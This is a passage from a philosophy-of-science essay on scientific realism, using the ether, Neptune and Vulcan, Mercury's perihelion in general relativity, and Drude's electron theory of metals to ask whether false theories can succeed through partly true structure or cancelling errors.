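In 1906 Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, divided theories in a similar way. The representative part of a theory consists of experimental laws and the mathematics that connects them. The explanatory part describes the hidden causes, which in Duhem's day were usually mechanical. He argued that when a theory is replaced, its successor keeps much of the representative part and discards the explanations. Duhem had little faith in explanations, but he thought that a good enough classification of the laws eventually reflects real relations among hidden things, and that successful novel predictions are a sign of this. By that standard, the bright spot shows that wave optics had some relations right but does not support the existence of the ether.

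John Worrall revived this position in 1989 as structural realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) describes the aim as having "the best of both worlds", by accepting both that success needs an explanation and that theories about the nature of things keep being overthrown. In Worrall's view, more than observed results passed from Fresnel to Maxwell, but less than a full account of what light is. Worrall returned to the ether in *How to Remain (Reasonably) Optimistic* (1994) to answer Laudan. In a passage that Saatsi quotes, Worrall writes that Fresnel was "as wrong as he could have been" about what oscillates, but right that optical phenomena depend on something oscillating at right angles to the light. If Worrall is right, the pessimistic induction is sound but applies only to claims about the nature of things, which a theory's success never supported.

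Worrall's view, called "epistemic" structural realism, is usually read as a limit on what we can know. James Ladyman argued in 1998 that such a limit does not help much, because it leaves hidden objects behind the equations, and science has repeatedly changed its account of those objects. He and Steven French defend "ontic" structural realism, the stronger view that structure is all there is. Much of their case comes from quantum mechanics. Two electrons in the lowest orbit of an atom have opposite spins along any direction, but the theory gives neither electron a definite spin of its own, and the two are alike in every other respect. Physics does not settle whether they are two individuals, distinguished by some identity that no experiment could detect, or not individuals at all. French and Ladyman conclude that we should stop treating individual objects as basic.

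Many critics reply that a relation needs things to relate. Ladyman and others answer that whatever looks like a thing may turn out on closer study to be a further set of relations, perhaps without end. Michael Esfeld and Vincent Lam hold the milder view that objects exist but all their properties are relations to other objects. Van Fraassen objects that if there is nothing but structure, the word "structure" no longer contrasts with anything, and it is hard to say how the physical world differs from a mathematical structure. Ladyman and French reply that physical structure includes facts about what can and must happen, which mathematics describes but does not contain.

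This debate about what quantum mechanics implies gives only limited help against the pessimistic induction. An argument that electrons are not individuals assumes that present physics is right about electrons, at least in its structure, which is part of what the induction puts in doubt.

### Newman's objection

Structural realists need to say how much we know when we know only the structure. Frank Ramsey suggested a method in 1929 that many of them have adopted. It replaces each term in a theory for something unobservable with a variable, and begins the result with "there is something such that". A small part of Fresnel's theory might read: "Each beam is a vibration of the ether, its brightness varies as the square of the vibration's amplitude, and the amplitudes obey Fresnel's equations." Its Ramsey sentence is: "There is some quantity belonging to each beam such that brightness varies as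 its square and it obeys Fresnel's equations." This sentence doesn't mention the ether, but its predictions about brightness are the same, and the electric field makes it true. The philosopher Grover Maxwell defended structural realism in this form in the 1960s and 1970s, and Worrall later accepted it.

The mathematician Max Newman had already found the weakness in 1928, when he criticised a similar view of Bertrand Russell's. If you learn that some relation puts the four people in a room in order from first to last, but not what the relation is, you have learned only that there are four people. This is because you can list any four people in some order, and in standard logic any such list counts as a relation. To describe pure structure is to say only that some relation with a certain form exists, and one always does if the world contains enough things.

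The same trick works on the Ramsey sentence about light. We can assign each beam a number equal to the square root of its measured brightness, with a plus or minus sign where the equations require one. If the brightnesses are as Fresnel predicted, these numbers make the sentence true, even if nothing in the beam oscillates. In 1985, William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman stated the general result that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if the theory is consistent, everything it implies about observations is true, and the world contains enough things, all of which an antirealist already accepts.

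The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several replies. Worrall and Elie Zahar accept that a Ramsey sentence expresses only empirical content, but argue that this is enough for a kind of realism. It is hard to see what an antirealist would reject in that realism. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi propose keeping words such as "extended", which apply to both observable and unobservable things, in the sentence. Demopoulos answers that the sentence still means only that the observations are right and that there are enough objects.

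A more promising reply is that the variables stand for natural or causally important properties, which would rule out numbers someone made up to fit. I think this blocks the trick with square roots, but it goes beyond structure, because "natural" and "causal" are not structural terms. Anyone who says that a real physical quantity in the beam obeys Fresnel's equations has begun to say what light is like. Ladyman instead denies that a relation is just a list of the things it relates, but he too has to rely on necessity, which goes beyond bare form.

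### How much structure survives

Fresnel's equations are also an unusually favourable example, because they passed into Maxwell's theory almost unchanged. Lorentz's formulas contain the magnetic permeabilities of the two materials and reduce to Fresnel's only when the permeabilities are equal, as they very nearly are for transparent materials. Most old equations survive only as approximations, as classical mechanics follows from quantum mechanics when Planck's constant is negligibly small. Others, including the equations for an elastic-solid ether, have no place in current theories of light. Boltzmann raised this difficulty in 1901 against physicists who wanted to keep the equations and drop the atoms. He pointed out that if the history of science discredits hypotheses because they do not last, it also discredits any equations that do not last.

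Structural realists usually respond with the weaker claim that later theories keep the well-confirmed relations among phenomena, within the range where those relations held. This is probably true, but it is close to saying that later theories keep the successful predictions of earlier ones, which antirealists also believe. Ladyman would add that later theories keep truths about what would have happened in other circumstances.

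It is also hard to tell in advance which principles will last. Adlam (2022), in *Operational Theories as Structural Realism*, makes this point about attempts to derive quantum mechanics from a few simple axioms. Before relativity, physicists would presumably have been confident, wrongly, that parallel rays of light never meet.

If the standard for shared structure is too loose, on the other hand, almost any two theories can meet it. Chemists who believed in phlogiston thought that burning, breathing and the conversion of metals to powder by heating were all the same kind of process, and that smelting was the reverse. Chemists still group these processes this way, although they now explain them with oxygen. Ladyman correctly counts this as continuity of structure, but it does little to show whether the central posits of present theories exist.

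Psillos attacks the distinction between structure and nature. In modern physics, saying what a property is amounts to saying which laws it obeys. We learn what electric charge is by learning how charged things affect one another, and there is no obvious point at which this stops being knowledge of structure and becomes knowledge of charge. Worrall's own description of Fresnel's achievement supports the objection, because it includes the claim that something oscillates at right angles to a ray of light. Saatsi points out that this claim is not purely mathematical, since it concerns the direction in which something physical varies.

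Saatsi instead asks which properties Fresnel's derivation used, and finds that it needed very few. Light must carry a quantity that depends on its intensity and the refractive index, and the total of this quantity must stay the same when a beam divides at a surface. Light must also have a directional property perpendicular to the ray. The square of this property gives the intensity, and its component along the surface is the same on both sides. A vibrating solid might have these properties, but so might many other things, including the electromagnetic field. On this account, Fresnel identified the right properties but attributed them to the wrong thing. MacCullagh's ether supports this reading because it vibrated at right angles to Fresnel's but gave the same brightnesses. In Maxwell's theory both directions are correct, Fresnel's for the electric field and MacCullagh's for the magnetic field.

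Saatsi's account fits the derivation better than Worrall's does, and it lets realists use a successful prediction to support a claim about something unobservable. They could not do this with Laplace's formula for the speed of sound, because everything left in its derivation was measurable. Nobody can see an amplitude with a direction and a timing, and a detector in the beam records only its square. When light is totally reflected inside glass, the reflected brightness is 100 per cent for both polarisations at every angle beyond 41.8°, so the shifts in timing that Fresnel predicted cannot be inferred from the brightness. He got them from the amplitudes, which counts against the antirealist view that the amplitude is only a calculating device. His success favours a claim about the amplitude that later theory has kept, although this claim is much more modest than the claim that an ether exists.

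### Did "ether" refer to the field?

Some realists argue that the word "ether" referred to something real. Their argument depends on the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke proposed for names in 1972 and Putnam extended to scientific terms. On an older view, a term refers to whatever fits the description its users have in mind, so "ether" refers to nothing, because no elastic solid fills space. On the causal theory, people introduce a term for whatever is responsible for certain effects, and it refers to that thing even if they describe it badly. C. L. Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg pointed out in 1982 that this allows "ether" to refer. If nineteenth-century physicists used the word for whatever is responsible for the phenomena of light, they were talking about the electromagnetic field.

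Laudan replied in 1984 that this makes reference trivial. Phenomena usually have some cause, so a term introduced for the cause of a phenomenon can hardly fail to refer. The theory also separates what people are talking about from what they think they are talking about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Aristotle, who on this theory could have been referring to motion along the straightest paths in curved space-time when he wrote about the natural motion of bodies.

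Psillos tries to set a stricter condition for reference. For him, a term comes with a core description of the properties by which the thing is supposed to produce its effects, and the term refers only if something has those properties. The core description of the ether includes storing energy while light is travelling. The electromagnetic field does this, so Psillos concludes that "ether" referred to it. He treats the solid and its molecules as models that helped physicists think.

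Saatsi objects that the ether's energy is a weak basis for claiming that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field. In the 1820s nobody could convert that energy into another form or measure it independently, and the minimal derivation of Fresnel's equations does not require the conserved quantity to be energy. Fresnel's success supports too little to identify any particular thing. Da Costa and French add that Psillos's division between core properties and mere models hides what changed with relativity, since Lorentz's ether still had a state of rest and the electromagnetic field has none. Worrall thinks the effort to establish reference misses the point, because people can refer to a thing and still be badly wrong about it.

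Realists and antirealists can agree that present physics describes something that extends through all of space, carries light at a finite speed and stores the light's energy in transit, but is not a solid and has no state of rest. Whether to call this "the ether, wrongly described" is mostly a choice about language. The physicist and philosopher Howard Stein observed that the ether resembles the modern field more than the indivisible atoms of antiquity resemble modern atoms, though we still say "atom" and no longer say "ether".

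The choice does affect Putnam's version of the pessimistic induction, which is about whether terms refer. That version fails on the simple causal theory, because "electron" will refer as long as something causes the trails in cloud chambers. But the term would then refer no matter how wrong physicists are about what electrons are like, so a realist who answers Putnam this way has not shown that anything else physicists say about electrons is true.

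## Newtonian gravity, Neptune and Mercury

Newton's theory of gravity had far better evidence behind it than caloric or the ether did. In this theory, any two bodies attract each other with a force GMm/r², where M and m are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. By the end of the nineteenth century, astronomers could use it to predict the positions of planets to within two or three arcseconds, about a hundred times more accurately than Kepler's rules allowed. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, the width of a small coin seen from four kilometres away.) Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, calls the theory "the exemplar of science at its best", but Einstein's theory still replaced it.

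Astronomers predict a planet's position by combining the law of gravity with a list of everything that pulls on the planet. A failed prediction can therefore mean that the law is wrong or that the list is incomplete. In the nineteenth century, Uranus and Mercury both departed from their predicted paths, and the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed in both cases that undiscovered bodies were responsible.

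### Uranus and the missing planet

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, but other astronomers had already recorded it 17 times as a star. No single orbit fitted both the old observations and the new ones, and by the 1840s the planet was more than an arcminute (60 arcseconds) from its predicted position. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović 2016) reviews the proposed explanations. The old observations might have been careless, but the new ones soon stopped fitting the predicted orbit too. A comet might have struck Uranus, but a single impact would not have kept changing the orbit. A resisting medium or a massive moon did not fit the data either. The remaining explanations were an unknown planet or a law of gravity that failed so far from the Sun.

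Le Verrier never doubted the law, and worked backwards from the errors to the planet that would cause them. A heavy planet far away can pull about as hard as a lighter one nearby, so he needed a starting value for the distance. He took it from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the known planets, which put the next one at about 38 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune near the position Le Verrier had predicted. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) puts the error in his prediction at 52 arcminutes, just under one degree.

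Realists could hardly ask for a better novel prediction than Neptune, but much of what Le Verrier believed about the planet was wrong. He put its average distance from the Sun at 36 times the Earth's, when the true figure is 30, and its orbital period at 217 years, when it is 165. He also gave it about twice its actual mass. His orbit was badly wrong as a whole, but it was elongated in a way that brought it close to Neptune's true path around the time of the discovery. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce was therefore too harsh when he concluded that Neptune was not the planet Le Verrier had calculated and that its discovery was a "happy accident". Peirce later worked out Neptune's mass from the motion of its moon Triton, and accepted that the planet could account for the behaviour of Uranus.

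Peirce had assumed that Le Verrier's planet must fit Le Verrier's description. On the causal theory of reference, Le Verrier was referring to whatever was disturbing Uranus, which was Neptune. Realists can use this argument more safely for Neptune than for the ether, because astronomers could observe Neptune through a telescope and measure its mass independently.

Neptune also violated the Titius–Bode rule, so a famous successful prediction had used a false assumption. But the success hardly depended on the rule. Le Verrier's final distance was a fifth too large, yet he still got the direction right, so it would have been enough to assume a planet somewhere well beyond Uranus.

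### Mercury and the planet that was not there

If Mercury and the Sun were alone, Newton's law would keep Mercury on the same ellipse forever. The other planets pull on Mercury, so the ellipse slowly turns, and its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, turns with it. In 1895 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb put the observed turning at 575.1 arcseconds per century, after allowing for the wobble of the Earth's axis. He calculated that the other planets should cause 531.7 arcseconds of this. Venus contributes most because it is the nearest, and Jupiter second most because it is the heaviest.

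The remaining 43 arcseconds would take three million years to turn the ellipse once. In 1859 Le Verrier put this excess at 38 arcseconds and proposed that an unseen planet, or a belt of smaller bodies, was orbiting inside Mercury's path. That year an amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing such a planet cross the Sun, and the press named it Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades but never confirmed it. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that Vulcan would need 1.6 times Mercury's mass to cause the whole effect, and people could then have seen it since antiquity.

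Newcomb considered several other hidden sources, including a slightly flattened Sun, and rejected all of them. Many would have disturbed the other inner planets in ways nobody observed. In 1894 Asaph Hall tried changing the law of gravity instead. If gravity is inversely proportional to distance raised to the power 2.00000016 rather than 2, Mercury's perihelion advances by the missing amount. Newcomb used this correction in his tables, but by 1903 Ernest Brown had shown that the Moon's motion did not allow so large a change.

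Physicists could not tell in advance that the 43 arcseconds threatened Newton's theory. Smith quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who points out that the Moon and two comets were also departing from predictions at the time, and that no anomaly "waves a flag" to announce its importance. Le Verrier's reasoning was as sensible in 1859 as in 1846, and only later evidence distinguished the two cases. Smith requires a hidden source to make some checkable difference besides removing the discrepancy that suggested it. Neptune had a visible disc, moved against the stars and held a moon in orbit, whereas Vulcan only accounted for the 43 arcseconds. Berche and Medina (2024) point out in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* that physicists face the same choice today over dark matter.

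### Einstein's 43 arcseconds

In general relativity, mass curves space-time, and planets follow the straightest available paths through it. Let u be 1 divided by the planet's distance from the Sun, φ the angle it has travelled round the Sun, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, and h a constant that measures how fast the planet sweeps out area. The orbit then obeys

d²u/dφ² + u = GM/h² + 3GMu²/c².

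Without the last term this is Newton's equation, and its solution is a fixed ellipse. For Mercury the last term is only about 8 parts in 100 million of the one before it. But it grows and shrinks in step with Mercury's approach to the Sun and retreat from it, so its effect builds up from one orbit to the next, like well-timed pushes on a swing. The ellipse turns forward on each orbit by

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)],

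where a is half the length of the ellipse and e, the eccentricity, measures how elongated it is.

For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.477 kilometres. For Mercury, a is 57.91 million kilometres and e is 0.2056, so a(1 − e²) is 55.46 million kilometres. The formula gives 0.000000502 radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds, per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits every hundred years, so the total is 43.0 arcseconds per century.

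Einstein presented this result in November 1915. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes an earlier attempt in 1913, when he and his friend Michele Besso calculated the effect from a preliminary version of the theory and got only 18 arcseconds. Einstein kept quiet about the figure and worked on that version for two more years, though he later listed the figure among his reasons for abandoning it. Karl Popper held that scientists should reject a theory when a prediction fails, and a strict follower of his would have dropped this one at once.

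Hall's altered exponent also gives 43 arcseconds for Mercury, because he chose it to fit that value. The results for the other planets show the difference between fitting Mercury's advance and having the right law. The table gives the extra advance in arcseconds per century, from figures Smith reports.

| Planet | Altered exponent | General relativity | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.37 | 42.98 | 43.1 |
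| Venus | 16.98 | 8.61 | 8.65 |
| Earth | 10.45 | 3.84 | 3.85 |
| Mars | 5.55 | 1.35 | 1.36 |

This was not clear in 1915, when astronomers put the excess for Mars at about 9 arcseconds, nearer to Hall's figure than to Einstein's. Einstein left the matter to the specialists.

In the 1960s Robert Dicke revived the idea that a hidden source caused part of the anomaly. He argued from measurements of the Sun's shape that its flattening accounted for about 4 of the 43 arcseconds. That would have left 39, as predicted by a rival theory he had developed with Carl Brans. Park, Folkner and colleagues (2017), in *Precession of Mercury's Perihelion from Ranging to the MESSENGER Spacecraft*, used radio signals from a probe orbiting Mercury and found that the flattening contributes only 0.03 arcseconds. They put the total precession at 575.31 arcseconds, of which the planets cause 532.30 and the curvature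 of space-time around the Sun causes 42.98.

### Newton's law as a limit

Einstein required from the start that his theory agree with Newton's where Newton's had worked. The two theories agree when gravity is weak and steady, bodies move much slower than light, and pressures inside matter are small. Einstein's equations then reduce to the equation Newtonians already used for the gravitational potential, which equals −GM/r outside a spherical mass. In general relativity this potential determines how fast clocks run, and the inverse-square law follows from that.

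1. A clock at rest at distance r from a mass M runs slow by the fraction GM/(c²r), compared with a clock far away. At the Earth's surface this is about 7 parts in 10 billion.
2. A clock moving at speed v runs slow by a further fraction, v²/(2c²).
3. A freely falling body travels between two nearby events along the path on which its own clock records the most time. It therefore keeps the total of GM/r + v²/2, added up over the journey, as small as possible.
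4. Mathematicians had known since the eighteenth century that Newton's laws of motion are equivalent to a condition of this form. Here they give an acceleration of GM/r² towards the mass.

A ball thrown into the air illustrates the third step. A clock on the ball would run faster higher up, but slower if the ball moved fast to get there. The ball's familiar arc is the path that balances these two effects so that the clock records the most time.

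The derivation uses only the effect of gravity on time. The curvature of space makes almost no difference to slow bodies, and Einstein told Besso that this is why Newton's theory is so simple. The curvature does affect the 43 arcseconds, though, and Einstein's 1913 calculation fell short because it omitted it.

Newton's law never becomes exactly true in this derivation. *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018) warns against the common statement that relativity turns into Newtonian physics as the speed of light goes to infinity, since the speed of light is a constant. The ratio of a body's speed to the speed of light can get smaller, but if it were zero for every body, nothing would move. Smith calls Newton's theory a "limit-case idealization", meaning that it does not hold exactly anywhere but can be as accurate as we like in suitable conditions.

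### What did not survive

In Newton's theory, the Sun exerts a force on the Earth across 150 million kilometres with no delay. Einstein's theory replaced this account: no force acts on a planet in free fall, and changes in gravity travel at the speed of light. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another through empty space, and he declined to guess at the mechanism. A realist can therefore argue that instantaneous action was never firmly part of his theory, although many later Newtonians accepted it and the calculations relied on it.

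Relativity also discarded absolute time. Newton held that whether two distant events happen at the same time does not depend on the observer. In relativity, observers moving past each other disagree. At a relative speed of 30 kilometres per second, the disagreement is a twentieth of a second for events as far apart as the Earth and the Sun, and about 250 years for events as far apart as our galaxy and Andromeda.

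Absolute space, a fixed background that would determine whether a body is really at rest, was partly unnecessary for Newton's predictions even in 1687. By his own laws, no experiment can distinguish rest from steady motion in a straight line. But he also used absolute space to define acceleration, and his predictions depended on that. Einstein replaced it with a space-time whose shape depends on the matter in it. In a letter of 1952, quoted by Janssen and Renn, he described the old background as "the phantom that affects everything but is not itself affected". Smith adds that Newton was wrong to distinguish free fall from the motion of a body with no force on it, because in general relativity they are the same.

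### Nearly right about what?

Newton's theory was nearly right in its numbers but wrong about what exists. Lyons's list of false theories with novel successes, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes Newtonian mechanics. Whether the theory was also approximately true depends on which of its claims must be nearly right.

Galileo's law that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate is an easier case. Newton corrected it, because gravity strengthens slightly as a body gets closer to the Earth's centre, by about 3 parts in 100,000 over a fall of 100 metres. *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020) uses the example to explain Ernest Nagel's view that a new theory can account for an old one by implying something close to it. Calling Galileo's law approximately true is uncontroversial because it describes how bodies fall without explaining why.

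Newton's theory explains gravitational motion by a force, whereas general relativity explains it by the curvature of spacetime, and there is no obvious scale for measuring how close a force is to a curvature. Even where a scale exists, how good the approximation is depends on the question. Absolute time is an excellent approximation for the solar system but useless for deciding what is happening in Andromeda now. The statement "Newton's theory is approximately true" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which claims are meant and over what range.

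The test for working posits gives a mixed result. To find Neptune, Le Verrier needed the planets to accelerate towards one another at very nearly GM/r², with no delay large enough to matter. He did not need the acceleration to come from a force, or the delay to be exactly zero. The claims he needed are still true, so the case does not refute selective realism. But they concern how visible bodies move, and an antirealist can accept them too. Neptune itself does not help the realist much either, because it was unseen in 1845 but not unobservable, and antirealists who doubt electrons don't usually doubt distant planets.

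Recovering the old law as a limit vindicates more than the old predictions. Smith's example is the Moon, which in the early twentieth century still strayed from its calculated position by up to 15 arcseconds, even after astronomers had allowed for more than 1,400 effects of gravity. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones showed that Mercury and the Sun seemed to stray in step with the Moon, in proportion to how fast each moves across the sky. The common cause was that astronomers used the Earth's rotation as their clock, and it was speeding up and slowing down. Atomic clocks later confirmed this. Spencer Jones could see the pattern only because most of those 1,400 effects were real and about the right size. If they had been numbers adjusted to fit the data, subtracting them would probably have left no clear pattern.

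Einstein's theory did not overturn these discoveries. Neptune is still the reason Uranus strayed. Smith thinks this knowledge of which things make a difference, and how much, has the best claim to be permanent. He reports that even Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientific revolutions change the meanings of basic concepts, agreed that the evidence for Newton's theory carried over to Einstein's.

Recovering Newton's predictions as a limit of general relativity does not recover his account of gravity as a force. The 2019 *Editorial Note* to Jürgen Ehlers's paper on the Newtonian limit explains that he built on work by Élie Cartan and others to develop a framework containing both general relativity and Newtonian gravity. Cartan's version of Newtonian gravity keeps Newton's predictions and absolute time, but gravity is curvature and falling bodies move freely, as in general relativity.

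The unobservable that did survive is the potential, −GM/r. Eighteenth-century mathematicians introduced it as an aid to calculation, and physicists now measure differences in it by comparing clocks at different heights. A selective realist choosing between the force and the potential in 1880 would probably have believed in the force and treated the potential as a calculating device. This supports Stanford's complaint that scientists are bad at telling which posits of a current theory will last.

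### No warning from inside the theory

Weinberg has argued that an approximate theory can support statements that are exactly true. His example is that the errors in Maxwell's equations become as small as we like for fields that are weak enough and change slowly enough. A similar statement holds for Newton's law, but it has to include the conditions under which the law is accurate, and nobody in 1880 knew them. Astronomers then could say only that the law had worked everywhere they had tested it.

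Astronomers had tested Newtonian gravity on an unrepresentative sample. The Sun's gravity is unusually weak and steady by the standards of general relativity, and Smith argues that astronomers could not have recognised this at the time. More care would not have helped, because every planet and moon they could study was in the same weak field.

Wells (2011), in *When effective theories predict*, partly disagrees. He argues that if physicists had always treated their theories as incomplete, they would have expected small corrections to Newton's law, and Mercury would not have surprised them. For example, multiplying the potential by 1 + R/r, where R is a fixed length, makes Mercury's perihelion advance. An advance of 43 arcseconds per century requires R to be about 4.4 kilometres.

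That length is hard to know in advance. The only constants in Newton's formula for the Sun's pull are G and the Sun's mass, M, and no combination of the two is a length. Using the Sun's radius instead would have made the effect more than 100,000 times too large. Getting a length from G and M requires dividing their product by the square of a speed. With the speed of light, c, 3GM/c² is 4.4 kilometres. Astronomers had known roughly how fast light travels since the 1670s, but nothing in Newton's theory connected that speed with gravity.

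## Drude's metals and Sommerfeld's atom: right answers from false theories

The successful calculations of Laplace, Fresnel and Le Verrier did not need the parts of their theories that physicists later abandoned. Paul Drude's theory of metals and Arnold Sommerfeld's theory of the hydrogen atom, both from the early twentieth century, are harder for selective realists to explain. Both theories used false assumptions to reach their best results, and many physicists think those results were right only because errors cancelled.

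### One ratio for every metal

Metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well. In 1853 Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz found that the ratio of the two conductivities is about the same for different metals at a given temperature, and in 1872 Ludvig Lorenz showed that it is proportional to absolute temperature. Dividing the ratio by the temperature therefore gives nearly the same figure for every metal, called the Lorenz number. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (Pizzochero 2025) gives a typical value of 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ WΩ/K² (watt-ohms per square kelvin), with sodium at 2.12 and niobium at 2.90.

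Drude offered an explanation in 1900, three years after the discovery of the electron. He treated the electrons in a metal as a gas whose particles move freely, exert no forces on one another, and change direction only when they hit the metal's stationary ions. Let n be the number of electrons per unit volume, m and e the electron's mass and charge, v² the average squared speed, c the electrons' heat capacity per unit volume, and τ the average time since an electron's last collision.

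1. An electric field E accelerates each electron by eE/m, so the electrons drift at an average speed of eEτ/m. The electrical conductivity is then σ = ne²τ/m.
2. Electrons arriving from the hotter side carry more energy than those arriving from the colder side. The thermal conductivity is κ = v²τc/3.
3. The Lorenz number is L = κ/σT = mv²c/(3ne²T). The time τ has dropped out.
4. In an ordinary gas mv² = 3kT and c = 3nk/2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy.
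5. Hence L = (3/2)(k/e)², or 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ WΩ/K². (Pizzochero gives 1.10.)

Everything that differs from one metal to another cancels out in the derivation, which explained for the first time why the ratio is nearly universal. Pizzochero counts the result as a novel prediction because Drude had not used the measured ratio to build the theory, though it fails the stricter test of novelty because the law was already almost fifty years old.

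The number itself is less impressive, at less than half the measured value. Pizzochero describes the gap as less than 0.00000002 WΩ/K², which is correct but unhelpful, since the measured value is only 0.000000024 WΩ/K².

### A slip that improved the answer

Drude's own figure, about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, was twice as large and much closer to experiment, but he got it by making a mistake. The derivation uses the time since an electron's last collision twice, to find how much speed the field has given the electron and how far away the electron picked up the heat it is carrying. Drude used half the average interval between collisions for the first and the whole interval for the second. *Drude's lesser known error of a factor of two and Lorentz's correction* (Singh, 2024) shows that a consistent treatment gives (3/2)(k/e)² rather than Drude's 3(k/e)².

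If collisions happen at random, the average time since the last collision equals the whole average interval between collisions. Halving the interval looks natural because a moment picked at random should fall on average halfway between two collisions, but that moment is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one. Sauer, in *Einstein and the Early Theory of Superconductivity, 1919–1922*, points out that Drude's half would be right if every flight lasted equally long. By Singh's argument, though, the heat calculation would then need the same half, and the ratio would still be 3/2.

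The slip has some scientific or philosophical significance, although Pizzochero says it has none. Sauer reports that the close agreement, to within 10 or 20 per cent, convinced most theorists, Einstein among them, that there was some truth in Drude's model. Without the slip, the theory was wrong by more than a factor of two. In 1905 Hendrik Lorentz did a more careful calculation from the same picture, allowing for the spread of electron speeds. His result, 2(k/e)², or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, agreed less well with experiment than Drude's had.

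### Two errors of about a hundredfold

In 1928 Sommerfeld applied quantum mechanics to the electrons in metals. At most two electrons, with opposite spins, can share the same state of motion. The electrons therefore fill the available states from the slowest upwards, and the last ones have to move very fast even at absolute zero. Their energy, the Fermi energy, is between 1 and 10 electronvolts in typical metals. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt.) The thermal energy kT is only about 0.025 electronvolts at room temperature. Most electrons cannot absorb so little energy because other electrons already occupy the states just above them, so only those near the top can take up heat.

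At 20 °C, a Fermi energy of 5 electronvolts is about 200 times kT. Drude's value for the electrons' squared speed is then about 130 times too small, and his heat capacity is about 60 times too large. The Lorenz number depends on the product of the two, so the errors nearly cancel, leaving a factor of 2.2, and correcting only one of them would make the prediction much worse.

| Squared speed | Heat capacity | Lorenz number (WΩ/K²) |
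|---|---|---|
| Drude's | Drude's | 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Quantum | Drude's | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Drude's | Quantum | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Quantum | Quantum | 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ |

Drude was also wrong about how the two quantities vary with temperature. In his theory the squared speed rises and each electron's heat capacity stays constant, whereas in the quantum theory the speed stays constant and the heat capacity rises. These errors cancel too, which is why Drude's Lorenz number does not change with temperature.

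Pizzochero concludes that making a false theory truer need not make it more successful. The third row of the table supports this only weakly, because it describes an impossible gas. If each electron's kinetic energy is 3kT/2 at every temperature, its heat capacity must be 3k/2. The second row is consistent, since the electrons could have a large fixed energy as well as the usual thermal energy. Its prediction is 60 times too large, so the conclusion still stands, but on one example rather than two.

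### Was it luck?

A realist can reply that Drude was bound to get roughly the right answer. If the same particles carry both heat and charge, and the same collisions slow both flows, then the number of particles and the time between collisions cancel, leaving only the heat each particle carries per degree, which is about k, and its charge, e. The only combination of these with the right units is (k/e)². On this view, Drude succeeded because he was right about the carriers, and his mistakes about their speed did not matter.

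Wang, Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lorenz Number and Electronic Thermoelectric Figure of Merit*, provide the best support for this reply. They derive the Lorenz number from two properties of the electrons, their heat capacity and the amount of charge a metal takes up when its electrical potential changes. For a gas of free electrons, their formula gives Sommerfeld's value, π²/3 times (k/e)², at low temperatures and Drude's value, 3/2 times (k/e)², at very high ones, and its value always stays between the two. Drude's value is exactly right for free electrons that are hot enough, though for a Fermi energy of 5 electronvolts this means well above 58,000 °C.

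But the argument from units is not enough at room temperature, because a metal has a second energy besides kT, the Fermi energy. The ratio of the Fermi energy to kT is a pure number, about 200 in the example above. Units alone would allow the Lorenz number to be (k/e)² multiplied by 200, divided by 200, or multiplied by any other function of that ratio. The second and third rows of the table roughly match the first two possibilities. The ratio cancels in the full quantum theory, but Drude's theory could not have shown this, since it contains no Fermi energy.

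The number does not cancel in the thermopower, the voltage per degree of temperature difference between the hot and cold ends of a metal bar. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois, *Drude theory of transport in metals* (2004), give it as −c/(3ne), which contains the heat capacity but not the speed. As Princeton University's *Joseph Henry Project Thermoelectric Battery* (2019) explains, Drude's assumptions then make it −k/2e, or −43 microvolts per degree, for every metal. The argument from units supports this answer as strongly as it supports (k/e)² for the Lorenz number, but using the quantum heat capacity reduces its magnitude to less than 1 microvolt per degree.

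Having the same carriers for charge and heat is not enough in other materials either. *Hydrodynamics of charged two-dimensional Dirac systems I* (2022) explains that the usual derivation also assumes that the same process limits both currents. This assumption can fail in very pure graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms. Near the point where the graphene has equal numbers of electrons and positively charged "holes", collisions between them impede charge flow, in which they move in opposite directions, much more than heat flow, in which they move together. *Universality in quantum critical flow of charge and heat in ultra-clean graphene* (2025) reports Lorenz numbers more than 200 times the standard value.

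The ratio can also take its standard value when the usual picture of carriers fails. In *The Wiedemann-Franz law in doped Mott insulators without quasiparticles* (2022), Wang, Ding and colleagues simulated a material whose electrons interact so strongly that no long-lived, particle-like carriers exist. At the lowest temperatures they could reach, the Lorenz number approached the standard value because contributions from the electrons' motion and from their interactions offset each other. A value near (k/e)² is therefore weak evidence for any particular account of what carries the current.

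A selective realist can still keep part of Drude's theory. Electrons do carry both heat and charge in ordinary metals, and Drude needed that assumption to explain why different metals have the same ratio. To calculate the ratio's value, he also needed the electrons' speed and heat capacity, and he got both badly wrong. Pizzochero calls the cancellation of these errors "purely accidental", which is a little too strong because the errors are connected. The University of Chicago's *Drude vs Reality* (2002) traces both to the fact that the electrons' energy is much larger than Drude thought but depends much less on temperature. Drude was still lucky that this connection made the errors cancel.

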